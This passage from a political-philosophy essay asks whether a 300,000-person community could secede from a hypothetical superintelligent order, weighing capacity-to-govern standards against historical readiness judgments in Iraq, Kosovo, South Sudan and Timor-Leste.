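A superintelligence might pass the test subject by subject, though, until little remained for anyone else to decide. Rost describes how this could happen under subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level that can make them effectively. In Rost's framework, authority should move upward only where lower levels have shown that they can't cope, and only as far as the failure requires, but Rost expects a more capable governor to create constant pressure to move more. For example, a local assembly sees how well the superintelligence handles epidemics and freely gives it the hospitals as well. Then a flood or a financial crisis persuades people to let it act outside its mandate, and afterwards they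 approve what it did because it worked. Health also depends on water, and water on farming, so nobody can say where the mandate ends.

Rost says that the requirement of demonstrated incapacity is trivially met when the higher level is better at nearly everything. That follows only if "incapacity" means doing worse than the higher level, which is the matching standard. Against a fixed threshold, a health service with a death rate of 4 has shown no incapacity. The pressure Rost describes would still be real, since a voter comparing the two death rates may not care about the distinction. Formal safeguards may not contain that pressure. In 2012, twelve national parliaments in the European Union objected that a proposed law on strikes and other collective action belonged at national level, which was enough to force a review. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so only because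 the proposal lacked political support.

Rost's principle applies to moving authority to a higher level, whereas the community wants to move it to a lower one. Its officials have never run a health service, so there is no record to judge them by. If the burden of proof falls on whoever wants power at the higher level, as the principle suggests, this lack of evidence favours the community. Yet an error could be deadly. The 3,000 deaths in the failed first winter imagined earlier would exceed the toll of losing ten children a year for almost three centuries. A handover in stages would help here too, since the community could run a few clinics first and see whether the death rate settled near 4 or climbed towards 25. The order would need to agree in advance what result counted as a pass. Otherwise it could keep saying that the community wasn't ready, as colonial governments used to say of their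 subjects.

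## Whether help from outside counts towards the ability to govern

Suppose the community's trial clinics reached the agreed death rate, but with vaccines and antibiotics from the superintelligent order's factories. The order could object that the community had shown only that it could protect its children with help. Whether the objection is fair depends on what a new polity may rely on when it claims to be able to govern.

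Kim Angell and Robert Huseby have examined this question most closely. In *Secession and Political Capacity*, they accept Altman and Wellman's fixed standard and ask which groups could meet it. Altman and Wellman expected the standard to prevent "hyper-balkanization", the scattering of tiny sovereign units inside larger states, because they thought such units couldn't protect human rights. Angell and Huseby think this claim is unsupported and false.

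### Inability that other people cause

Tiny states seem unable to govern partly because they can't defend themselves. Angell and Huseby reply that an aggressor who destroys a group's ability to govern doesn't destroy the group's right to govern. A conquered country can no longer protect anyone, yet the conqueror has violated its right of self-determination, so it must still have that right. Altman and Wellman similarly argue that a colonial power can't cancel a colony's claim to independence by withholding the money the colony needs to show it can govern.

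The remainder condition makes some rule of this kind unavoidable. Suppose a government threatened to poison the remaining state's drinking water if a region left. The departure would then leave behind a state that couldn't protect its people, and if the cause of the failure made no difference, the region would lose its right to leave. The government could achieve the same result through the capacity condition by threatening to poison the region's water instead. No theory can let the old state veto a departure in this way, because opponents of secession could then cancel the right whenever they were willing to threaten enough harm.

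Angell and Huseby conclude that other people's wrongdoing never counts against a group's ability to govern. Their examples support a narrower claim, because in each of them the party that causes the harm also wants to rule. A newly independent valley might instead face pirates from a third country who would kill thousands of people if the old state's navy didn't keep them away. The old state wouldn't be benefiting from its own misconduct if it cited this danger. It has a samaritan reason to go on protecting the valley, including the residents who voted to stay, and the earlier argument from risk implies that such a grave danger removes the right to leave. A safer principle is that no party may cite an inability that it would itself wrongfully cause. On that principle, the superintelligent order couldn't seize the community's medical shipments and then cite the shortage as evidence that the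 community can't govern itself.

### From a mountain valley to a hermit

After setting armies aside, Angell and Huseby turn to schooling and health care, which they consider the hardest human rights for a small polity to secure. Their first case is Aran, whose 10,000 people speak their own language and oppose Catalan independence. If Catalonia left Spain, Aran might want to leave Catalonia. It would then have to fund schools and clinics from its own taxes and staff them largely with its own people, and these services wouldn't be as good as Catalonia's. Because there is no agreed threshold for adequate services, Angell and Huseby claim only that Aran's wouldn't necessarily be inadequate. This seems right, but it doesn't yet show that tiny states can govern.

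The second case doesn't depend on the threshold. In it, Jeff Bezos turns one of Amazon's American warehouses into a sovereign state called Amazonia, with perhaps a hundred friends and relatives as citizens. He flies patients to the world's best hospitals and flies tutors in. Amazonia's capacity to govern comes from his money and from foreigners willing to accept it, so a polity can secure excellent health care and schooling with hardly any people or land.

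Amazonia might still fail to protect other rights. Angell and Huseby presume that a polity able to manage health care and schooling can manage the rest of Altman and Wellman's list, but the list includes a fair hearing before an independent tribunal. If a citizen accused Bezos of assault, Bezos would be paying the judge and would own the courtroom. Hiring a surgeon doesn't raise this problem, because a surgeon doesn't have to be independent of the person who pays. The case therefore shows that a small state can provide health care, but not that it can provide a fair hearing.

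Monaco is a better example because it is an actual state. It covers less than two square kilometres and has about four times as many people as Aran, and its wealth buys schools and hospitals that are generally considered adequate. It also has working courts, though judges from France have long sat on them, and France is responsible for its defence. Smallness alone clearly doesn't disqualify a community from governing itself. But Monaco's dependence on France has also exposed it to French pressure. When the two governments quarrelled over taxes in 1962, France set up customs controls at the border, and the following year Monaco agreed to tax changes that France wanted.

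Angell and Huseby also use the real village of Baarle, where pieces of Belgian territory lie inside the Netherlands and smaller pieces of Dutch territory lie inside those. If the residents of one piece seceded, and the country they left willingly let them keep using its schools and doctors, their rights would be as secure as before. Their capacity would come from the state they had left. This case is the closest to the community's, and the inference holds as long as the old state stays willing to help. Angell and Huseby assume that all such help is voluntary.

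A place like Aran that can't afford every service it needs could pool services with others, as small countries pool their armies in alliances. One valley might run the cancer hospital and another the technical college. Angell and Huseby suggest that such a group would have a conditional right to leave, once it had made suitable agreements. Its capacity to govern would then come partly from its partners' promises. It would be strange to reject this, since existing states also pool services. Barbados has shared its highest court of appeal with other Caribbean countries since 2005. Pooling needs partners with something to contribute, though, and five valleys that all bought their medicines from the same factory would be no safer for pooling.

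The last case is the lone hermit, who already has her schooling and waives health care, as a patient may refuse treatment. She withdraws to her own patch of woodland, where she has food and water and bothers no one. Angell and Huseby think her claim is the hardest to deny, because it needs neither wealth nor helpful neighbours. They argue that a state couldn't avoid her claim by educating only people who promise never to secede. Human rights don't depend on such a promise, and a state that withheld them from anyone who refused to make it would forfeit its legitimacy.

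It is doubtful that the hermit needs no health care just because she refuses treatment. A patient who refuses an operation today can accept it tomorrow, and the hospital must still treat her. The hermit may also change her mind, for example if her appendix bursts. If her old state would take her in, she depends on outside help, like the residents of Baarle. If it wouldn't, she has given up much more than the patient has. Also, if someone kills a hiker on her land, somebody has to investigate, and she may be the main suspect. These problems don't justify forcing her to return, but they suggest that she has a claim to be left alone rather than a claim to sovereignty.

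### Whether the theory becomes a theory of consent

Angell and Huseby draw two conclusions from the hermit. If one person can hold the right of self-determination, Altman and Wellman are wrong to say that it belongs irreducibly to groups. And if any educated adult who forgoes health care may withdraw from a faultless state, that state seems to have authority only over people who accept it. This is close to the consent theory that Altman and Wellman reject.

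They don't regard this as a refutation. Other things being equal, they think it is good for fewer people to live under governments they reject, and for small groups to be free to try forms of political life from which others might learn. They add that, to be fair, people who leave must not end up with more resources per head than those they leave behind. They also accept that the danger of chaos may often be a reason not to exercise the right to secede.

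Limiting secession to groups seems a weak defense of Altman and Wellman, because two hermits are a group and it is hard to see why adding the second should make the difference. Wellman has a stronger reply in his 2005 book, where he explains why a state can't let everyone opt out. One person's departure has no noticeable effect on public order, so each person could stop paying taxes and still enjoy the peace that others pay for. Since everyone can reason this way, people would keep leaving until nobody was left to keep the peace.

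This reply gives the state no reason to stop the first hermit from leaving, since that departure changes nothing. But it shows that the theory isn't a strict consent theory, because the remainder condition lets a state refuse further departures once they would ruin it. A strict consent theorist would have to let even the last taxpayer go. The result is odd, since a person's right to leave would depend on how many others had left before her, but it isn't the collapse that Angell and Huseby describe.

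Their description is more accurate under a superintelligence. The superintelligent order could presumably keep the peace around any number of gaps in its territory, so the remainder condition would hardly ever stop an adult who wanted to go alone. But a community that secedes has to be able to provide health care, because its majority can't waive it for the children and unwilling voters it takes along.

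### Four ways of relying on the superintelligent order

The community could make everything itself, or it could depend on the order to varying degrees. These arrangements differ in how well they protect people, how much self-government they leave, and what would happen if the supply stopped.

| Arrangement | Are rights protected? | Does the community govern itself? | What happens if supply stops? |
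|---|---|---|---|
| It makes everything itself | Probably not | Yes | There is no supply to stop |
| It buys medicines and goods | Yes, if it can pay | Yes, if it has other suppliers or large stocks | People die once the stocks run out |
| It hires the order to run hospitals or courts | Yes, perhaps very well | Only while people at home could take the work back | Treatment or trials stop at once |
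| It keeps the order as guarantor of last resort | Yes, even in a disaster | Yes, if agreed rules limit when the order may step in | Nothing, until the next disaster |

A community of 300,000 people couldn't manufacture the full range of modern drugs, though making everything itself would keep it safe from any embargo. At Britain's rate, well over 1,000 of them would have type 1 diabetes, and most of those would die within weeks or months without insulin. Angell and Huseby observe that no country makes all of its own medicines, although the United States and Japan come close. If the capacity condition required self-sufficiency, nearly every existing state would lose its claim to independence. The goods a polity buys must therefore count towards its ability to govern.

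Buying medicines would put the community roughly where Iceland is now, except that it might struggle to pay. A superintelligence could make most things more cheaply, and might want little from the community beyond minerals or the use of land. Angell and Huseby's condition of fairness may help. It is mainly meant to stop rich regions from leaving with too much, but it seems to allow a poorer group to leave with an equal share. With an equal share per head of the order's wealth, the community could probably buy medicines for a long time.

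Iceland can also change suppliers, but the community might not be able to. In *A Liberal Theory of International Justice*, Altman and Wellman object to inequality between countries only where it leaves the poorer one open to exploitation and oppression. A community that buys all its insulin from one maker is plainly open to both. It could reduce the danger by buying part of its supply elsewhere. Unopened insulin keeps for a year or more in a refrigerator, so the community could also store enough to last while it built a small plant or found another seller. It could then survive losing the order's trade, though the loss would be expensive.

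Hiring the order to run hospitals would threaten self-government less than hiring it to run courts. Surgeons work within limits that others set on spending, patient consent and who is treated first. The community's officials would still be governing if they kept setting those limits, but a hospital that chose its own priorities would soon be governing in their place. Altman and Wellman place adjudication among the first set of powers that make up sovereignty. A superintelligence that ran the courts would decide who went to prison, which the ban on advanced AI excludes, and it would also have to judge disputes between the community and itself.

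Barbados and Monaco use foreign judges and are still states, so a community can use an outside court and still govern itself. But Barbados used to send its final appeals to the Privy Council in London, and it could stop because the region had experienced lawyers to sit on a court of its own. If the community hired the order for every trial, after twenty years nobody living there would have conducted one. Its parliament could still cancel the contract, but then no one could try the people in custody. Whether the community governs itself under such a contract depends on whether it keeps enough working judges to take over.

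As guarantor of last resort, the order would do nothing in an ordinary year but would step in if, say, the water system failed. That would remove most of the danger of a disastrous first winter. Iceland similarly has no army and relies on its NATO allies for defence, yet it governs itself. The most important question is who decides when the guarantor acts. If the order could step in whenever it thought best, the community would be independent only as long as the order approved of the community's actions. If only the community's leaders could call for help, the officials responsible for a disaster might refuse to admit it.

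A treaty could specify in advance what would trigger outside help, such as a town going three days without clean water, and let a third country judge whether it had happened. It could also set a date by which the helpers must leave. But nobody would notice if the guarantee lapsed, and a government that expected rescue might spend too little on its own repair crews. Regular drills without the order's help would expose both problems.

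The order may owe this kind of help anyway. Angell and Huseby leave open whether states must assist groups that lack capacity, but Wellman's samaritan duty covers some cases. Restarting a pumping station would take a superintelligence almost no effort, and 300,000 people would be in danger without it. Their choice to leave wouldn't excuse abandoning them, just as a climber's choice to climb doesn't excuse a rescue team from helping, and the children wouldn't have chosen to leave.

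Even if groups could count on rescue, living beside a superintelligence would not automatically satisfy the capacity condition, because emergency help is not the same as running a country. A community that needed rescuing every month would in effect be governed by the order. The condition can reasonably require that a community be able to get through an ordinary year with its own officials and the goods it buys, with the guarantee of rescue counting only for rare disasters. Buying from several sellers and having a guarantee on agreed terms would meet this test without handing over any power to govern.

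### When refusing to trade becomes obstruction

Amazonia would be in trouble if the United States closed its borders and airspace to it. Angell and Huseby say that if other countries were willing to sell to Amazonia, the blockade would arguably breach the duty not to interfere, so the resulting shortage couldn't count against Amazonia's right to secede. On their view, blocking other people's sales is worse than merely failing to give aid.

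By this test, the superintelligent order would be withholding help if it declined to sell its own insulin to the community, and obstructing the community if it turned back a ship carrying insulin from elsewhere. It could also obstruct less visibly, by paying every foreign manufacturer not to deal with the community or by forbidding the community's chemists to copy a drug whose formula they already knew. In both cases the community would have had the medicine if the order had done nothing.

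Refusing to sell can also be wrong. If the order had spent decades replacing local clinics and drug factories with its own supply, stopping deliveries on independence day would be like a surgeon walking out halfway through an operation. The order would owe the community at least enough time to build a replacement. It would be just as suspect for the order to sell to everyone else but announce that it would sell nothing to the community if it seceded. As in the threat to poison the water, though more mildly, the order would be creating a danger in order to have a reason to refuse secession.

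Unlike threatening to poison water, refusing to sell to someone is normally permissible. But if the goods are vital to protecting people's rights and the order could supply them at almost no cost to itself, the samaritan duty forbids it to let people die for lack of them, though it may charge a fair price. If the goods aren't vital, the community can still meet a fixed standard without them, so the refusal doesn't affect its ability to govern. On a matching standard, however, withholding even a drug that the community could manage without might be enough to make it fail.

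International law protects trade less than this moral argument does. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on American pressure against Nicaragua, which included a general trade embargo declared in May 1985. The court held that the embargo breached a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries, but it didn't accept that such economic pressure violated the general rule against intervening in another state's affairs. Without a treaty, therefore, a state is largely free to stop trading, so the community would need to secure its trade agreement before it left.

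Courts have been more willing to protect passage. In mid-December 2022, a group of Azerbaijanis began blocking the only road from Armenia into Nagorno-Karabakh, a breakaway region of Azerbaijan with an Armenian population, according to DW's *UN court orders Azerbaijan to end Nagorno-Karabakh roadblock*. The International Court of Justice found evidence of shortages of food and medicine, the Armenian news site Massis Post reported. In February 2023 the Court ordered Azerbaijan to take all measures at its disposal to ensure that people, vehicles and cargo could move freely. The Court rejected Armenia's request for an order restoring gas and other utilities, according to Opinio Juris' *The ICJ and the ECtHR's Provisional Measures in the Lachin Corridor* (2023). It found too little evidence that Azerbaijan was cutting them off, so the ruling doesn't establish that a state may do so.

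The court's order didn't save the region. That September Azerbaijan took it by force, and more than 100,000 people fled, nearly the whole Armenian population. The community couldn't expect a court to enforce a ruling against a superintelligence either. A trade treaty would make clear when the superintelligent order was in the wrong, but only stockpiles and other suppliers would keep people alive during the dispute.

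## What past judgments of readiness for independence show

Before the community could sign a trade treaty as an independent polity, somebody would have to decide that it could govern itself. Rulers and international bodies have made such decisions about real peoples since the 1920s. Those peoples were leaving rule by other humans, but their judges also had to predict how a government that had never governed alone would perform.

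### The League's five conditions and Iraq

After the First World War, the victors took over Germany's colonies and the Arab lands of the Ottoman Empire and ruled them as "mandates" on behalf of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. Britain received Iraq, which it was supposed to oversee only until the country could stand alone. A Permanent Mandates Commission in Geneva read the ruling powers' annual reports and advised the League's Council.

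When Britain proposed to end the Iraqi mandate, the Council asked the commission how anyone could tell that a territory was ready. In June 1931 the League of Nations commission replied that readiness was "a question of fact and not of principle", which only careful observation over a sufficient period could settle. It then listed five conditions. A territory needed:

- a settled government, with an administration that could keep essential services running;
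- the ability to maintain its territorial integrity and political independence;
- the ability to keep the peace throughout its territory;
- enough money for the normal needs of government;
- laws and courts that would give equal and regular justice to all.

This is close to Wellman's capacity condition, and the League of Nations commission treated it as a fixed standard. When it applied the list to Iraq that November, the commission endorsed Britain's view that Iraq didn't have to reach an ideal standard of efficiency or compare with the most advanced nations. It also counted help from outside. Iraq's own forces couldn't have held off a foreign aggressor, but the commission found that Iraq met the second condition because League membership would bring security guarantees and a 1930 treaty bound Britain to defend it.

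The commission had little independent evidence that Iraq met the conditions on its list. It admitted that it had never observed Iraq's administration at first hand. It relied on British reports, British answers to its questions, and petitions from Iraqis and others that reached it with British comments attached. On whether Iraq had a working administration and could keep the peace, it accepted the British representative's word because it had no information to the contrary. Britain finally persuaded it by declaring that if Iraq proved unworthy of confidence, "the moral responsibility" would be Britain's. Without that declaration, the commission wrote, it couldn't have contemplated ending the mandate.

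Britain had reason to overstate Iraqis' ability to govern themselves. The mandate was expensive and Iraqis resented it, while the 1930 treaty let Britain keep air bases in Iraq after independence. People usually worry about the opposite, that a ruler will understate its subjects' abilities so that it can stay.

The League admitted Iraq on 3 October 1932. In August 1933, after a clash with armed Assyrians, Iraqi soldiers and local tribesmen killed Assyrian villagers in and around the northern town of Simele. The Assyrians were a Christian minority that included many refugees from Turkey. Estimates of the dead range from about 600 to 3,000.

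The commission had seen that minorities were at risk. In June 1931 it had advised the Council to tell Britain not to relax its supervision of their situation, and it had noted the Kurds' fear of losing British protection. It responded by asking Iraq to guarantee minority rights, under terms that let any member of the Council raise a breach and the Permanent Court of International Justice rule on disputes. Iraq gave the guarantees, but they did not prevent the massacre at Simele. Britain discouraged an international inquiry afterwards, and the League spent the following years looking for somewhere else for the Assyrians to live.

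The third condition required the government to be able to keep the peace, and the British representative had said that the army and police could cope with anything reasonably foreseeable. The army was strong enough to control the north, and it used that strength to kill civilians. Bakr Sidqi, the general responsible for the killings, overthrew the government in 1936. Wellman requires a new polity to be willing as well as able to protect its members' rights, and the commission had much less evidence about the government's willingness than about its ability.

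### Why the General Assembly rejected the test

In December 1960 the UN General Assembly took the opposite position, declaring in Resolution 1514 that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". The UN yearbook's account of the debate, *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, records a vote of 89 to 0 with 9 abstentions. Forty-three African and Asian countries, most of them recently independent, had sponsored the text.

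The sponsors argued that progress towards independence had often been slow, that large areas were still under colonial rule, and that this endangered peace. The Soviet representative said that colonial powers were using every means to delay independence where liberation movements were strong, partly to secure the position of European settlers. The resolution also describes subjection to foreign rule as itself a denial of human rights. If so, the ruler can't make up for the wrong by governing well until independence.

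Britain replied that circumstances differed. It still ran 29 territories with fewer than a million people each, 14 of them with fewer than 100,000, and it said their inhabitants had to think carefully about their future. Australia said that people in eastern New Guinea would have had no immediate hope of self-government without the administration's efforts. The United States warned that ending colonial rule wasn't enough without sound planning for what would replace it.

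Both sides could cite the Congo, which had become independent from Belgium in June 1960. Its army mutinied within a week, and the mineral-rich province of Katanga declared secession with Belgian support. The Congo had fewer than thirty university graduates, which seems to show the danger of independence without preparation, but Belgium had run the schools for half a century. Altman and Wellman's point about a coloniser that withholds money applies equally to one that withholds education.

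The resolution calls for immediate steps to transfer all powers without conditions or reservations, even though the word "pretext" might seem to allow delay for honest reasons. The Assembly still refused to set a deadline. A Soviet amendment requiring independence by the end of 1961 failed by 29 votes to 47, with 22 abstentions.

The resolution gives the community less support than it first appears to. It covers trust territories, colonies and other lands that had not yet become independent, and its sixth paragraph condemns any attempt to break up an existing country. When Guatemala proposed adding that self-determination could never impair a state's territorial integrity, Indonesia's representative replied that the text already covered the point, and Guatemala withdrew the amendment. The governments that rejected a test of readiness for colonies were unwilling to let their own provinces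 leave, whether or not they were ready. Wellman's argument from the wrongness of colonial rule is an attempt to settle whether the community is more like a colony or a province.

A day later the Assembly adopted a companion resolution, 1541, under which a territory could also reach full self-government by associating freely with an independent state or by merging with one. A territory that wanted to merge had to have reached an advanced stage of self-government first, so that its people could make a responsible choice. The Assembly therefore kept a test of preparedness for merger after dropping it for independence. This makes sense if a mistaken merger is harder to undo than a mistaken independence. By the same reasoning, a port that wanted to rejoin the superintelligent order permanently might need to show more preparedness than one that wanted to leave it.

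### Kosovo's eight standards

The UN revived the test of readiness in Kosovo. After NATO's air campaign in 1999, it took over governing the province, which legally remained part of Yugoslavia and later of Serbia. About nine in ten of Kosovo's people were ethnic Albanians who wanted independence, and most of the rest were Serbs who didn't. In 2002 the head of the UN mission, Michael Steiner, announced a policy of "standards before status", under which talks on Kosovo's future would wait until its institutions had met a set of requirements.

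The requirements included democratic institutions, the rule of law, human rights, freedom of movement, the return of displaced Serbs and dialogue with the Serbian government in Belgrade, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation. They began as vague benchmarks. On 31 March 2004 the UN published a 120-page plan for meeting eight standards, according to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting's *Kosovo* (2005).

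The plan came out two weeks after riots in which Albanian crowds attacked Serbs and other minorities across the province. IWPR reported 20 dead and some 900 injured, and its later *Special Report* counted 19 dead and thousands driven from their homes. According to the United States Institute of Peace, foreign governments kept the standards and a planned review in mid-2005 mainly because they did not want to reward the violence. Crisis Group (2004), which studies conflicts, called this "only half a policy" and warned that Kosovo might become ungovernable.

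The riots can support either side of the argument about preparedness. They were direct evidence that Kosovo's majority was not protecting its minority, which is what the standards were supposed to measure. But Crisis Group's *Kosovo* blamed the riots partly on frustration with the unresolved status, along with the economy and the legacy of the war, so making Kosovo wait until it met the standards had, to some extent, made them harder to meet.

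The test was also unfair to Kosovo's elected leaders, because they controlled only part of what the UN was judging. The UN kept the final say over the courts and the police, so it was partly responsible for any failure of the rule of law. Belgrade, which opposed independence, could make it harder for Kosovo to meet at least two of the standards by refusing to hold a dialogue and by discouraging displaced Serbs from returning.

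After the riots, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked the Norwegian diplomat Kai Eide to review the whole operation, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 November 2004 from the Secretary-General* (2004). In 2005 Eide carried out a second review, on whether talks on status should begin. He found uneven progress on the standards, with the most in building new institutions, according to a summary reproduced by the blog Kosovo Report (2005). UN News' *Kosovo* (2005) reports that he thought the prospects for a multi-ethnic society "grim". He still recommended starting the talks, and Annan agreed. Eide told the broadcaster RFE/RL that a few more months would probably achieve little on the standards, and that halting the political process would be counterproductive.

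So the UN dropped its policy without deciding that Kosovo had passed. Eide compared the likely results of going ahead with those of waiting, which is a different test from whether a country meets a list of requirements. In 2007 the UN's envoy, Martti Ahtisaari, proposed independence under international supervision. Serbia refused, Russia blocked the plan in the Security Council, and Kosovo declared independence in February 2008 anyway. It has since held competitive elections and hasn't returned to war, though it remains outside the UN. Its Serb-majority north is still tense, and armed Serbs killed a Kosovo policeman there in September 2023.

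### South Sudan and Timor-Leste

South Sudan became independent in July 2011 without a test of this kind. A 2005 peace agreement ended two decades of civil war, in which about two million people had died, and promised the south six years of self-government followed by a vote. In January 2011 nearly 99 per cent voted for independence.

South Sudan had very little to govern with at independence. Oil supplied about 98 per cent of its revenue and reached the sea only through Sudan's pipelines. About a quarter of adults could read, and there were hardly any paved roads outside the capital. The army was a collection of former rebel forces and militias whose loyalty depended on their commanders and their pay. In January 2012 the government shut down its own oil production in a dispute with Sudan over pipeline fees, cutting off most of its income. In December 2013 fighting broke out in the capital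 between soldiers loyal to President Salva Kiir and soldiers loyal to Riek Machar, the vice-president he had dismissed. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated in 2018 that the war had caused about 380,000 excess deaths, roughly half of them from violence.

South Sudan would have failed the League's list on nearly every count, so it is the best evidence in favour of testing for readiness. But the alternative to independence was continued rule by the government in Khartoum, under which the south had suffered so much that even a strict remedial theorist would have allowed it to secede. Refusing independence in 2011 would have required explaining how sending the south back would have been safer. The community, by contrast, would be leaving a government under which its people were safe.

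East Timor had the most thorough preparation of the four. Indonesia invaded the former Portuguese colony in 1975. In August 1999, 78.5 per cent of voters rejected autonomy within Indonesia, and militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed over a thousand people and wrecked most of the buildings. From October 1999 the UN ran the territory with full power to make and carry out laws, and brought Timorese into its cabinet only gradually. The country became independent as Timor-Leste in May 2002.

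The UN had to create the security forces from nothing. Together with Timorese leaders, it drew the army's first battalion from former guerrillas and recruited some of the police from men who had served under Indonesia. The two forces distrusted each other. In early 2006 the government dismissed nearly 600 soldiers, more than a third of the army, who had protested about discrimination. In the fighting that followed, soldiers and police shot at each other, at least 37 people died, and about 150,000 of the country's million people fled their homes. Foreign troops returned at the government's request, and the last UN mission stayed until the end of 2012.

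Timor-Leste recovered, and power has changed hands peacefully several times. In September 2025 student protests led parliament to cancel a plan to buy cars for its members, and the following month the country became the eleventh member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It is still poor in 2026. Its largest oil and gas field has stopped producing, and the fund that pays for most of the budget could run out in the 2030s unless the government spends less or opens new fields.

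About 50 of every 1,000 Timorese children die before the age of five. That is roughly half the rate at independence, but twice the UN's target and more than twice Indonesia's rate. Timor-Leste therefore fails the fixed standard at the threshold used earlier. It would also fail a matching standard, assuming it would have shared Indonesia's progress had it remained part of Indonesia. Few people think Timor-Leste should return to Indonesian rule for these reasons.

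### What small size and secession cost

A few famous cases can't show whether small or newly seceded states generally do worse. In *Small States, Small Problems?* (2000), the economists William Easterly and Aart Kraay compared 33 states that had under a million people with more than 120 larger ones. After controlling for region, they found that the small states were richer per head and grew no more slowly. The small states' growth varied more from year to year, partly because they traded more and so were more exposed to changes in world prices.

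This evidence makes it hard to argue that a population of 300,000 is too small in itself, but the sample has a selection problem because it contains only places that became states and remained states. It leaves out Newfoundland, a self-governing British dominion with just under 300,000 people. In the Depression its government couldn't service its debts, and in 1934 its legislature handed power to a commission that London appointed. Britain had promised to restore self-government once the island could support itself. The island was solvent again by the 1940s, but Britain then offered Newfoundlanders a choice that included union with Canada, which they chose by 52 per cent to 48 in 1948.

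In *The Economics of State Fragmentation* (2022), Jo Reynaerts and Jakob Vanschoonbeek used data from 1950 to 2016 to estimate what each newly independent country's income would have been if it had not declared independence, based on countries that had resembled it beforehand. They found that independence lowered income per head by about 20 per cent in the long run. The loss tended to be smaller where the new state opened its trade or became more democratic.

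Losing a fifth of its income wouldn't usually make a state unable to protect people's rights. Iceland would still be richer than France after such a loss. But the community's income would probably fall by much more than 20 per cent. That figure is an average over the end of empires and the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, where the old state was often poor or collapsing. The community would be leaving a far more productive economy than those and giving up its main technology.

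### How well the judgments predicted

The table lists the cases and adds Mauritius, for which the economist James Meade made a forecast as an outside expert. In 1961 he doubted that the crowded island, which depended on sugar, could provide work for its growing population without becoming poorer.

| Case | Judgment beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1932 | Ready, on British evidence | Massacre within a year, a military coup within four |
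| Mauritius, 1968 | Poor prospects | A stable democracy, now one of the richest countries in Africa |
| Timor-Leste, 2002 | Ready after UN government | Collapse of the police in 2006, then recovery |
| Kosovo, 2008 | Standards only partly met | No return to war, a continuing dispute with Serbia |
| South Sudan, 2011 | No test | Civil war within three years |

The judgments in these cases were poor guides, sometimes overestimating readiness and sometimes underestimating it. But five cases, picked because they are well known, are not enough to tell us how accurate such judgments are in general. Testing for readiness may also have changed how things turned out. Kosovo built some of its institutions because the UN demanded them, and it might have done worse without the UN's standards.

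The more useful pattern seems to be that in Iraq, Timor-Leste and South Sudan, the disaster began when armed men turned on a minority or on one another. Counting trained judges, budgets and clinics would not have revealed this danger. Those judging the community's readiness should therefore ask who commands the police, who could overrule that person, and what would happen if each side in a disputed election had loyal officers. A superintelligent order across the border might deter a civil war, which would leave the community less exposed than South Sudan, but it could not give people the habit of obeying court rulings against their own side.

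### Who should judge

The League's commission had no stake in Iraq comparable to Britain's, but it got its evidence from Britain. A neutral panel that depends on the ruler for its facts will tend to reach the ruler's conclusions, whether the ruler favors independence or opposes it. In Kosovo the UN had its own staff on the ground, but it was examining institutions that it partly ran, and it wanted to avoid both a war and an embarrassing failure. Resolution 1514 removed the problem of biased judges by no longer requiring a judgment of readiness, but this meant that nobody could postpone independence even where a disaster was foreseeable.

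A second superintelligence, separate from the one that governs and with nothing to gain whether the community leaves or stays, might judge readiness better than the League could. It could examine every clinic and police station, and question the superintelligent order's evidence as an equal. It might foresee a breakdown like that of 2006 from the way recruits were chosen. Because a warning from an accurate and impartial judge is not a pretext, such a judge would undo much of the case for Resolution 1514. If it found a 10 per cent chance of 3,000 deaths in the first winter, ignoring the warning would be reckless.

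People would first need reason to believe the judge was disinterested. Its makers might also have made the superintelligent order, or the two systems might share assumptions that neither could detect. Humans can check forecasts more easily than motives. The judge could publish predictions about the trial period, such as each clinic's death rate or how often officers would disobey a court order, and people could compare them with the results. A good record in ordinary months would be weaker evidence of how well it predicts rare catastrophes, where trust matters most.

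Even perfect foresight would not make readiness for independence purely "a question of fact", which is what the commission thought it was. The judge could predict that 4 of every 1,000 children would die, but no forecast could settle whether that was good enough. Perfect foresight would also not refute Resolution 1514's claim that subjection is itself a wrong, because that claim doesn't depend on the ruler being biased.

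If the community's members object to a superintelligence having final authority over human beings, they can hardly let one decide whether they may leave. They could accept it as an expert witness. A human panel would set the threshold in advance, hear its forecast and the superintelligent order's objections, and give its decision with reasons. The panel would often follow the forecast, as courts follow good forensic evidence, but it could also ask what would have to change for the answer to be yes. A superintelligence could probably answer that question in detail, though an ordinary examiner would struggle with it.

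### Independence in stages

Almost all of these peoples reached independence in stages, so stages alone guarantee very little. Iraq had about twelve years under the mandate, and South Sudan had six years of self-government. Timor-Leste had less than three years under the UN and has turned out better than South Sudan. The powers transferred at each stage, and who received them, seem to have mattered more than how long the stage lasted. In South Sudan, the former rebels received the oil money and the army during the interim years, but nothing was built that could restrain them. In East Timor, the UN did most of the governing at first, and the Timorese had little time to practise before it left.

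The open-ended stage in Kosovo did harm because people couldn't tell when it would end or whether anything they did would end it. A fixed date would have avoided that, but South Sudan had a fixed date and reached it unprepared. The community and the superintelligent order could agree to transfer each power on a set date unless the order identified a specific failure and persuaded the panel that it was likely to cost lives. Any postponement would expire unless the order proved its case again.

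Supervision after independence is another option. Under Ahtisaari's plan, which Kosovo accepted when it declared independence, an international representative could annul laws that broke the agreement, and foreign judges sat on some of the most sensitive cases. The representative's office closed in September 2012, after four and a half years. A looser arrangement has lasted much longer in the Cook Islands, where about 15,000 people have governed themselves since 1965 in free association with New Zealand. New Zealand helps with their defence, and they may end the association by their own decision.

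The Cook Islands' arrangement looks much like the guarantor of last resort described earlier, and it would suit a community that wanted most of the independence with less of the danger. It works partly because New Zealand is a democracy with little to gain from interfering. Under a superintelligence, the right to end the association would matter only if, as with hired courts, the community still had people who could take over the work again.

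## Whether people used to advanced AI could run a state without it

Human officials ran every state in history without advanced AI, and some ran them well. In 2010 Iceland had about 320,000 people, and fewer than 4 of every 1,000 children there died before the age of five, which is the rate assumed earlier for the new polity. So a population of the community's size can reach that rate with human doctors and imported medicines.

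This shows that the work is within human ability, but not that every population could do it. Most adults could learn Japanese, but that doesn't mean they could interpret at a trial next week. Icelandic doctors in 2010 had learned from older doctors, in hospitals that had been running for decades. After a generation under the superintelligent order, the community might have no such doctors or hospitals. To govern itself, it would need people with the right skills, working institutions with usable records, and a supply of goods that its members could use and repair.

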